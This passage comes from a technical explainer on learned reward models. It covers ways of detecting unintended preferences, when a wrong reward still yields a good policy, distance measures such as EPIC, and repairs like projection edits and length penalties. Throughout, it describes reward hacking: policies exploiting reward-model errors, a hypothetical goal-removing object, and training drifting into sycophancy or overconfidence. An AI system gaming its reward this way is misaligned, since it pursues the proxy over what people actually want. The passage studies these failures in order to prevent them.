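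The two researchers did not expect their version of the method to work well as an open-ended search. They had examined only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest gaps, out of about 155,000, and knew that they had missed features. They also didn't compare the method with reading high-scoring responses and testing whatever stood out. The reward model was poor, so its crude rules may be weak evidence about newer ones. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features with the method before building their automated search. They report that it was less fruitful, but still consider it viable.

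### Access, blind spots and false leads

The methods differ in how much of the reward model a researcher needs to see, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Method | Access needed | What it can miss | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive token search | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Preferences that need more than one token | One-word answers are unlike normal responses |
| Automated bias search | Scores for chosen texts | Rare features, and faults the judge shares | Rewriting can change several things at once |
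| Generated explanations | Scores for chosen texts | Behaviours unlike those in the explainer's training data | A difference can predict the preference without causing it |
| Direct contributions | Weights | Components that act through later ones | A large contribution may be the same for both responses |
| Activation patching | Weights and internal activity | Components that have a backup | A swap can create activity that no real text produces |
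| Sparse autoencoders | Weights and internal activity | Concepts missing from the dictionary | A feature's name may not match what it does |

Only the developers can use any of these methods on the private reward models behind commercial chatbots. OpenAI found the reward for goblins with a simple search over scored outputs, but it started from a word it already suspected.

For a developer with full access, searching over behaviour seems a better place to start than internal methods. It applies to any reward model that outputs a score, and its findings are texts that a person can read and disagree with. Internal methods have so far worked better for examining concepts that somebody had already named. They may be more useful for explaining a fault once a search has found it, and Wang and colleagues suggest trying them on the preference for triple spaces.

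## When does a wrong computation produce a bad policy?

A developer who finds an unintended preference, such as the one for triple spaces, still doesn't know how much harm it will do. Reward functions that look very different can have the same best policy, and a reward function that is almost always right can have a best policy that is terrible.

### Rewards with the same best policy

Neither positive scaling nor potential shaping changes how policies rank. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two changes into one definition. Two reward functions are equivalent if, on every possible step from a state $s_t$ to the next state $s_{t+1}$,

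$$\text{second reward} = \lambda \times \text{first reward} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number and $\Phi$ gives each state its potential.

The shaping terms cancel when added up over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

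If the last state has zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy. In this example, the discount factor is 0.9, the starting state has a potential of 2 and the last state has a potential of 0.

| Route | Shaping on each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the end | −2 | −2 |
| Through a state with potential 5 | 2.5, then −5 | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 |
| Through a state with potential 10 | 7, then −10 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

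The third route looks attractive after one step, but the policy loses everything it gained on the next.

A time limit can end an episode in a state whose potential isn't zero. In a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds the leftover term by $\gamma^{324}$ times the largest potential, which is less than 4% of that potential when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

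Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that their theorem also has a converse, which is that no other change to the reward for a transition, apart from rescaling, preserves them in every environment.

More changes are harmless if the environment is fixed. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards then rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by scaling, by shaping, and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, giving a reward of 1 for any flip of a fair coin is equivalent to giving 2 for heads and 0 for tails. If someone later replaces the coin with a biased one, the two rewards are no longer equivalent.

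Even equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. In the navigation task, one potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway to the goal, shaping adds at most 0.12 for a good step. Stepping into lava there gives 0.5, because the episode ends and the potential resets from −0.5 to 0. The discounted shaping total is the same whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so the best policy still avoids the lava, but an inexperienced policy could easily learn to step into it.

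Scaling can also matter in practice, because doubling every score in RLHF has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Scale also affects training speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that RLHF is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them all correctly. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores for those likely responses, so reducing the variance a million-fold makes the bound 100 times larger.

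### Policies trained on the wrong rule

Michaud and colleagues trained policies on their learned rewards and measured how much true reward the policies earned. Surprisingly, the policy trained on the gridworld model earned almost exactly the same true return as one trained on the true reward, both with one goal and with two.

A small calculation shows how this is possible. With two goals, the model output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. If the lower value is −0.05, then

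$$\text{learned reward} = 0.05 \times \text{true reward} - 0.05.$$

Multiplying the reward by 0.05 is harmless. Subtracting 0.05 at every step is also harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy loses the same amount. If reaching a goal ends the episode, the subtraction slightly penalizes delay, which only encourages the agent to reach the goal sooner. The subtraction would be dangerous if the agent could end the episode another way, such as by falling into a pit. The model's real outputs probably varied from step to step, so the equivalence would only be approximate, but reaching a goal was still the agent's best option.

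The Atari results were worse. The researchers trained policies for 10 million steps on either the true reward or a learned one, with the score either displayed or removed. They had trained all the reward models on screens that displayed the score. The last column is the learned-reward return divided by the true-reward return.

| Game | Score display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Share |
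|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Breakout model relied on the ball and the Seaquest model on the score display. Yet training on the Breakout model yielded a slightly smaller share of the true-reward return than training on the Seaquest model when the score was shown, and a much smaller share when it wasn't.

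In Seaquest, removing the score reduced what the policy trained on the learned reward earned by 24%, and what the policy trained on the true reward earned by 47%. The rise from 41% to 58% came from the second policy's larger drop, so it doesn't mean that removing the score improved the learned reward. The policies, like the learned reward, receive the screen as input, so removing the score may have affected them directly. The paper gives one figure for each condition and no measure of how much repeated runs varied, so the small differences could easily be noise.

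A sensible cue did not guarantee a good reward. The Breakout model output 0 and 1 at the right times, yet its policy earned only 39% of the return available from the true reward. Small errors may partly explain this. If a policy scores once every 50 steps, an error of 0.02 on every step adds up to as much reward as scoring a point, and the policy can learn to reach states where the error increases its reward.

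The score display is a better cue than it seems because, as long as it is visible, the policy can change it only by playing the game and scoring points. The brake light is different because the driver can switch it on without any good reason to brake.

### An object that removes the goals

The gridworld rule was harmless because the agent could make a goal disappear only by reaching it. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that makes every goal disappear when the agent touches it.

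Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps unless the agent reaches a goal first. The goal is 10 steps away and the object is 5 steps away. The learned rule, as the researchers conjectured it, gives a reward of 1 whenever the new image shows no goal.

| Behaviour | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Wander without touching anything | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Touch the object on step 5, then wander | 46 | 0 |

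Touching the object earns 1 on each of steps 5 to 50, so under the learned reward it is worth 46 times as much as reaching the goal. The true return is zero because there is no longer a goal to reach. Better reinforcement learning would only help the agent find the object more reliably.

This is the same reward model that trained an almost perfect policy in the two-goal test. Gleave and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour reveals no mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Good behaviour in one environment is evidence that the learned reward ranks the best state available there first, but it is little evidence that the rest of the ranking is correct.

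### How much of the ranking has to be right?

Skalse and colleagues, who defined unhackable rewards, illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. A reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the two rooms are worth more.

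Getting the values slightly wrong can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never reverses a preference, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards wrongly favour the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen. In this example, a reward can safely ignore details only if together they don't matter more than something it does count.

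This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 60%, earns 0.6 on average. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleaning the kitchen earns 0.5. Under the true reward, the first policy earns 0.6 and the second earns 1.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all randomised policies are allowed, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return.

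Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies allows other unhackable rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem behind this result needs an extra condition: the policies must not differ along only one dimension in how often they take each action in each state. This minor correction leaves the main conclusions intact.

*Correlated Proxies* argues that this standard is too restrictive, and almost every useful reward model would indeed fail it. A reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward may never be hacked.

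### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make the difference large without changing which policies are best. The difference can also be too small. A reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, but if all their values are tiny, the difference between them is tiny too.

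Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores harmless differences. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward $R$ into a standard form. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ with a random action and arriving in a random state, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The standard form is

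$$C = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}.$$

Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $m(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$ and $m(s')$ by $\Phi(s')$, apart from a constant. The second term of the formula therefore subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the third adds $\Phi(s)$, which undoes the shaping. The last term cancels the constants.

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

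$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so EPIC does too.

The researchers tested EPIC on a task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways and also wrote one by hand, called Mirage, that was designed to produce a misleading EPIC distance. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward on two sets of transitions, and the return under the true reward of a new policy trained on it.

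| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, random and expert behaviour | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preference pairs | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, from states | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, from states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

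For the learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward predicted a good policy, even in a second maze where the wall had moved and the old policies would have run into it. But a randomly moving agent rarely reached the remote spot, so on random behaviour Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than any learned reward, even though the policy trained on it was among the worst. The problem with Mirage showed up only when distance was measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

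Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much true return a policy can lose. The bound is proportional to a factor $K$, which measures how much more common a transition is under the best policies than in the test set. If one test transition in 10,000 is at the mirage and the policy stays there forever, $K$ is at least 10,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice.

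Another weakness of EPIC, according to *STARC*, is that its bound on lost return depends on the size of the rewards instead of the gap between the best and worst returns. If that gap is small, a policy can lose nearly all the available return even when the bound is low. *STARC* proposes other distances that give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the version closest to EPIC had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. However, it is harder to compute in large environments. In one robot task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been zero.

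*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises another problem. EPIC's standard form pairs states at random, including pairs that no agent could move between. A learned reward was not trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them may be meaningless.

EPIC's most serious limitation is that it compares two rewards, so developers must already have one they trust. Developers who need to learn a reward usually don't. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and favouring the largest group of similar ones. This could expose a computation that arose by chance in one training run, but reward models trained on the same red and blue boxes might all rely on colour.

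### Simplifying a reward before inspecting it

When Jenner and Gleave remove shaping from a learned reward, they need no reference reward, because a person inspects the result. One version of their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left|r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi_\theta(s') - \Phi_\theta(s)\right|,$$

so that the person only has to examine the few rewards that remain far from zero. Another minimises the jumps between consecutive rewards. In larger environments, $\Phi_\theta$ is a small neural network. The method only needs the reward model's outputs.

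They also tested simplification on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. They trained one reward model on preferences generated from the true reward, and another on preferences that also favoured progress towards the goal, as human preferences often do. Simplification made both rewards easier to read, especially the second. As in the gridworlds, some noise remained that shaping could not explain.

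The method can show that an odd-looking reward is harmless, but not how much a remaining oddity matters. Developers usually have to train a policy to find that out.

### Retraining from scratch

A reward model and a policy often train together, with people comparing examples of the policy's latest behaviour. Researchers then usually judge the method by how well that policy performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that this only tests whether the reward is useful along the path that one policy took during training. They freeze the finished reward, train a new, randomly initialised policy on it, and compare how much true reward the two policies earn.

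In the maze, the policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. The new policies got −27.3 and −30.7.

McKinney and colleagues found a similar failure with preference pairs on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used 2,000 comparisons in every setting but varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps. Each setting had 10 reward models, and they trained 5 new policies on each. Longer training made the original policy better but the new policies worse.

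The researchers think the cause was the data. A well-trained policy mostly produces good running, so most comparisons were between two good clips. With only 1 million steps of training, the comparisons covered the whole range from poor to good. A new policy starts out moving badly, and a reward model that has seen little bad movement may give it poor guidance. They did not test this explanation directly, and longer training had no such effect in a small gridworld.

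The problem was easier to see in a second gridworld, which had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and some reward models accidentally gave high rewards to squares there. The original policies still did well, but some of the new ones earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models made the accidental rewards smaller, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

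Retraining doesn't require developers to write down the true reward, since a person can watch the new policy and judge it. But retraining is expensive, and the new policy may fail because reinforcement learning went wrong rather than because of the learned reward. Developers therefore also need to check whether the learned reward scores the worse policy higher than the better one.

A reward function that produces a good policy can produce a worse one after more training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on repaired rewards for controlling traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. The new policies were close to optimal on all three tasks, but performance on the glucose task deteriorated when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used.

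### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Mirage had a tiny error on the test transitions, but its best policy was disastrous. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, at any fixed error above zero, the policy that is best under the learned reward can still have high regret. Error here is the average gap between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is the true return that a policy loses compared with the best policy under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

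The theorem applies to a bad policy if the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. There is then a reward function with an error below $\varepsilon$ for which that policy is optimal.

The proof constructs such a reward by copying the true reward everywhere, except that every action the bad policy takes gets the maximum reward. The bad policy then earns the maximum on every step, so no policy can beat it. The copy is wrong on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the error there is at most the full range of the reward, so the average error is below $\varepsilon$.

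Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training data shows a robot spinning on the spot, which should get a reward of 0. A reward model that gives 1 for spinning and is otherwise perfect has an average error of only 0.01 on this data. But a policy that spins all the time gets the wrong reward on every step.

A counterpart to the theorem shows that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every state and action. But the required error can be extremely small. With a million equally common state-action pairs, a model could concentrate all its error on one pair, so the average error would have to be below 0.0000001 to ensure that no reward is off by more than 0.1. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.99, errors of 0.1 per step could shift a policy's estimated return by 10 out of a possible 100. Someone choosing between two policies could therefore pick one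 whose return is up to 20 lower.

Fluri and colleagues also showed that RLHF's drift penalty doesn't remove the problem in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related result for policies learned from a fixed dataset. For any learning method, there is a true reward for which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average squared error of the best available reward model and $C$ is larger when policies can move further from the data. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, raising $C$ from 1 to 100 raises $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

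These worst-case results prove that a bad reward function with low error exists, but not that training is likely to find one. The spinning arm in Reacher is evidence that training sometimes finds one, since the reward model there had high held-out accuracy.

### When a wrong algorithm is harmless

Whether an error matters also depends on the policy's starting point. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied which responses become more likely as a policy trains. Their proofs use a simplified policy that answers a single prompt, but they also ran experiments on real language models.

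An error usually does no harm if it gives a response a score below the policy's average at the start, because training tends to make such responses rarer, unless the response is actually the best one. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response, but this guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. If the other quantities in the guarantee's formula are set to 1 and the policy may change by at most 10 percentage points, the affected responses must start with a probability below about 9 in a million. Doubling the training time lowers this limit to about 4 in 10 billion.

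Some reward errors help training. A policy can get stuck writing mediocre answers because it rarely produces excellent ones to learn from. A reward model that scores the mediocre answers too low can help it move past them. Shang and colleagues used these ideas to weight ranking errors by their likely harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

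A wrong algorithm is therefore harmless, or nearly so, under any of these conditions:

- Its rewards differ from the true ones only by scaling and shaping.
- It still favours the right behaviour among everything the policy can do in its environment, as the gridworld model did with two goals.
- The policy can't produce the false cue without also earning true reward, as with a visible score display.
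- The inputs it scores too highly are ones that the policy won't reach during training.
- The behaviour it wrongly encourages costs little, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

Only the first condition carries over to every environment, and confirming it requires knowing the true reward. The others can stop holding when somebody changes the environment, trains for longer or uses a more capable policy.

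## Can an unwanted computation be removed?

Developers who find an unwanted preference can retrain the reward model on examples that contradict it, or edit the trained network so that the preference affects the score less. Both approaches usually weaken the preference. A policy trained on the repaired reward is much less certain to be better, and researchers have seldom tested whether it is.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

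The reward model that favoured red boxes needed examples in which a large blue box beat a small red one. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They searched their reward models' original training data for preference pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature. The label stayed the same, so a model that fits the new pair has to learn that jargon doesn't make up for a worse answer.

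They fine-tuned their reward models on 1,500 such pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. They then repeated their earlier test, in which two versions of a response differ in one feature.

| Feature | Version with more of it scored higher, before | After | Fall in disagreement with people, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 3.6 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 15.1 |
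| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | 17.9 |

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with jargon 20.9% of the time. Relative to these rates, retraining removed nearly all of the excess preference for jargon and a little over half of the excess preference for length. The average score on the general benchmark RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

The results for length in the last column are less encouraging. The longer version's win rate fell by 14.9 points, but disagreement with people fell by only 3.6 points. If no verdicts moved towards the longer version, about 9 pairs in every 100 changed for the better and 6 for the worse. The models apparently learned to score longer answers lower in general, without learning much about when a longer answer is better.

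The design of the new pairs may explain this. The added feature is always in the worse response, so a model can fit the pairs by penalising the feature when it should only ignore it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained models separately on lists and on agreement with the user, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement. Before retraining, the models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. With only 100 test pairs per feature, both increases could be chance, but they are in the direction one would expect if the models had learned to penalise the features.

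This kind of retraining needs a list of features to start from. He et al. take theirs from a trained explainer's accounts of a reward model's choices, keeping the features that seem unrelated to quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) writes no new pairs and instead changes the weights of existing ones, drawn from a population of 74,508. This raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a plain correct answer competes with a more elaborate wrong one. The weights were weakly correlated with formatting such as bullets and headings, but the correlations almost disappeared among pairs of similar length, so the method seems to have worked mainly through length.

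### Projecting a feature out of the score

Fein and colleagues left the network's weights alone and changed only the final vector $h$, from which the reward head computes the score. They recorded $h$ for answers with a feature, such as a hedge, and for the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, which they call a probe:

$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} \rVert}.$$

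For each new response, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which removes the component along $p$ completely. For example, if $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$, then $p \cdot h = 3$ and the new vector is $(5, 0) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $p$. If the reward head's weights are $w = (1, 1)$, the score falls from 5 to 0.8. In general, the score falls by $\alpha (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$, which is the feature's strength in the response times the weight the reward head gives it, scaled by $\alpha$. The network still computes the feature, but the score no longer uses that direction.

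The method reduced the effect of length on reward in both kinds of model. In the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, which had penalised padded maths answers, the method reduced the penalty.

In the hedging tests, every edited model tended to score the direct version higher on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and the hedged version higher where it couldn't. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which the general preference for directness had hidden.

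The edit for answer order made a significant difference in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% before any edit to 69.3% with all the edits combined. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant loss, but they allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

The effect of the edit also depends on its strength and on the model. For answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, the full-strength edit roughly doubled the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's favoured label and correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. At one and a half times that strength, the correlation was about zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full-strength edit reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so it had removed useful information along with the bias.

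The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. A single direction for agreement can't separate the two cases, because they differ in whether the user's answer is true. They also judged that a reward model's preference for the style of particular language models is too entangled with content to be repaired this way.

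### Editing the reward head, features or neurons

With a linear reward head, removing a direction from $h$ gives exactly the same score as removing it from the weights $w$:

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p.$$

A developer can therefore make the change once, in the reward head, instead of for every response. Choosing the direction and the strength is harder.

BiasReducer has the best evidence of the editing methods published in 2026, because Liu and colleagues tested it on five reward models and then used reinforcement learning to train policies on an edited one. The method first trains an encoder in which some dimensions represent length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy and similar attributes. The training data includes natural differences between responses, such as word counts, and responses rewritten to add or remove an attribute. The method then finds the direction in $h$ that varies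 with each attribute, and picks the edit strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy too much on held-out preference pairs. For a new set of responses, it applies the edits for the attributes that seem to influence the scores most, which requires no preference labels.

Accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 on another test of bias. On the Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The table shows the results of training two small policies on either the original reward model or the edited one, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

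| Policy | Reward model | Quality, 1–10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

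Policies trained with the edited reward gave shorter and less sycophantic answers of about the same quality or better. But Liu and colleagues trained policies with only one of the five reward models, and it was one of those the edit had improved most.

The policy results matter because the benchmark gains alone could be misleading. A model that always favoured the plainer answer would get a perfect score on the hard part of RM-Bench. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested an existing length correction that came close to doing this. The correction raised one reward model's accuracy on the hard part from 49.8% to 80.1%. On the easy part, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

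Shinoda and colleagues use a gentler method of their own. They identify the neurons (less than 2% of the total) whose activity correlates with length, bold text and three other features, and fix each one at its median value. The benchmark gains were small and mixed. Policies trained on preference labels from the edited models did somewhat better in comparisons that adjust for length, but a simple length penalty did even better on that measure.

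*SteerRM* switches off ten formatting features found with sparse autoencoders. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and fell by 5.1 on the easy part. The paper argues that separating the features first is essential, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But that comparison subtracted the same vector from every response, formatted or not. Fein and colleagues' projection subtracts only as much of a vector as each response contains, and it didn't cause a comparable drop.

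### Reward bias substitution

The main objection to these repairs, raised in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is that training still favors other easy ways to score well after a feature is removed from the reward. Training that had been making responses longer may instead make them more confident, for example, and the repair will still pass a test that measures only length.

To make this precise, Lamparth and colleagues start with a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, collected in a vector $\Phi$, and a fixed test distribution of prompts and responses. A reward model's linear reliance on the features is

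$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi \tilde{R}],$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the learned reward. These are the coefficients of an ordinary regression of the reward on the features, so $g_i$ estimates how much the score rises with feature $i$ when the other listed features stay the same. The standard single-feature correction subtracts that contribution:

$$\tilde{R}' = \tilde{R} - g_i \phi_i.$$

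The corrected reward has exactly zero reliance on feature $i$ on the test distribution, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. Measuring reliance again on the same data will therefore give a good result, whatever happens to the policy.

Researchers can evaluate how the correction affects the policy by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward rises or falls and whether any spurious feature other than the target changes.

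| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### An example with two features

Suppose the learned reward is $2 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{confidence}$, with both features measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Its reliance is 2 on length and 1 on confidence. The correction for length leaves a reward equal to confidence alone.

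If the starting policy's features follow bell curves, the best policy under RLHF's usual drift penalty shifts the average of the features by $\Sigma g / \beta$. Here $\Sigma$ contains the features' variances and covariances in the starting policy's responses, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose that long answers tend to contain more hedges, so that the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5. The shifts are then

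$$\text{length: } g_L - 0.5\,g_C, \qquad \text{confidence: } g_C - 0.5\,g_L.$$

| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $g = (2, 1)$ | +1.5 | 0 |
| Corrected, $g = (0, 1)$ | −0.5 | +1 |

The original reward favoured both confidence and length. The preference for confidence had no visible effect, because longer answers contained enough extra hedges to cancel it out. The reward was exactly linear, so the correction removed the length term completely, but the policy then became one standard deviation more confident.

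### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a real policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a recent Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
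| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended answers | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

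The strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) was harsh, since it gives an answer that is 34 tokens shorter an extra 2.7 points, equivalent to a 94% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. A milder correction might do less harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Some of it may come directly from the pressure to write less, which would be overcorrection alongside substitution.

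Other correlations between features could cause similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so penalizing length could also encourage flattery.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, distances between rewards and any combination of them, even if the score can use the true reward of every test response.

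The two-feature example shows why if we add accuracy as the true reward. The correction removes a weight of 2 from length, so it shifts every other property by −2 times that property's covariance with length in the starting policy's responses. Four starting policies can therefore give four different results with the same reward model, correction and test set.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
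|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +1 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +1 | −0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

The published proof has the same structure, with four starting policies and everything else fixed. It shows only that benchmark scores can't guarantee a good outcome, not that they are useless. It assumes that the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. A developer who tests on the starting policy's own responses can measure these covariances, which is enough to predict the result in this simple example. Such predictions become unreliable when training pushes the policy towards responses it almost never produced before.

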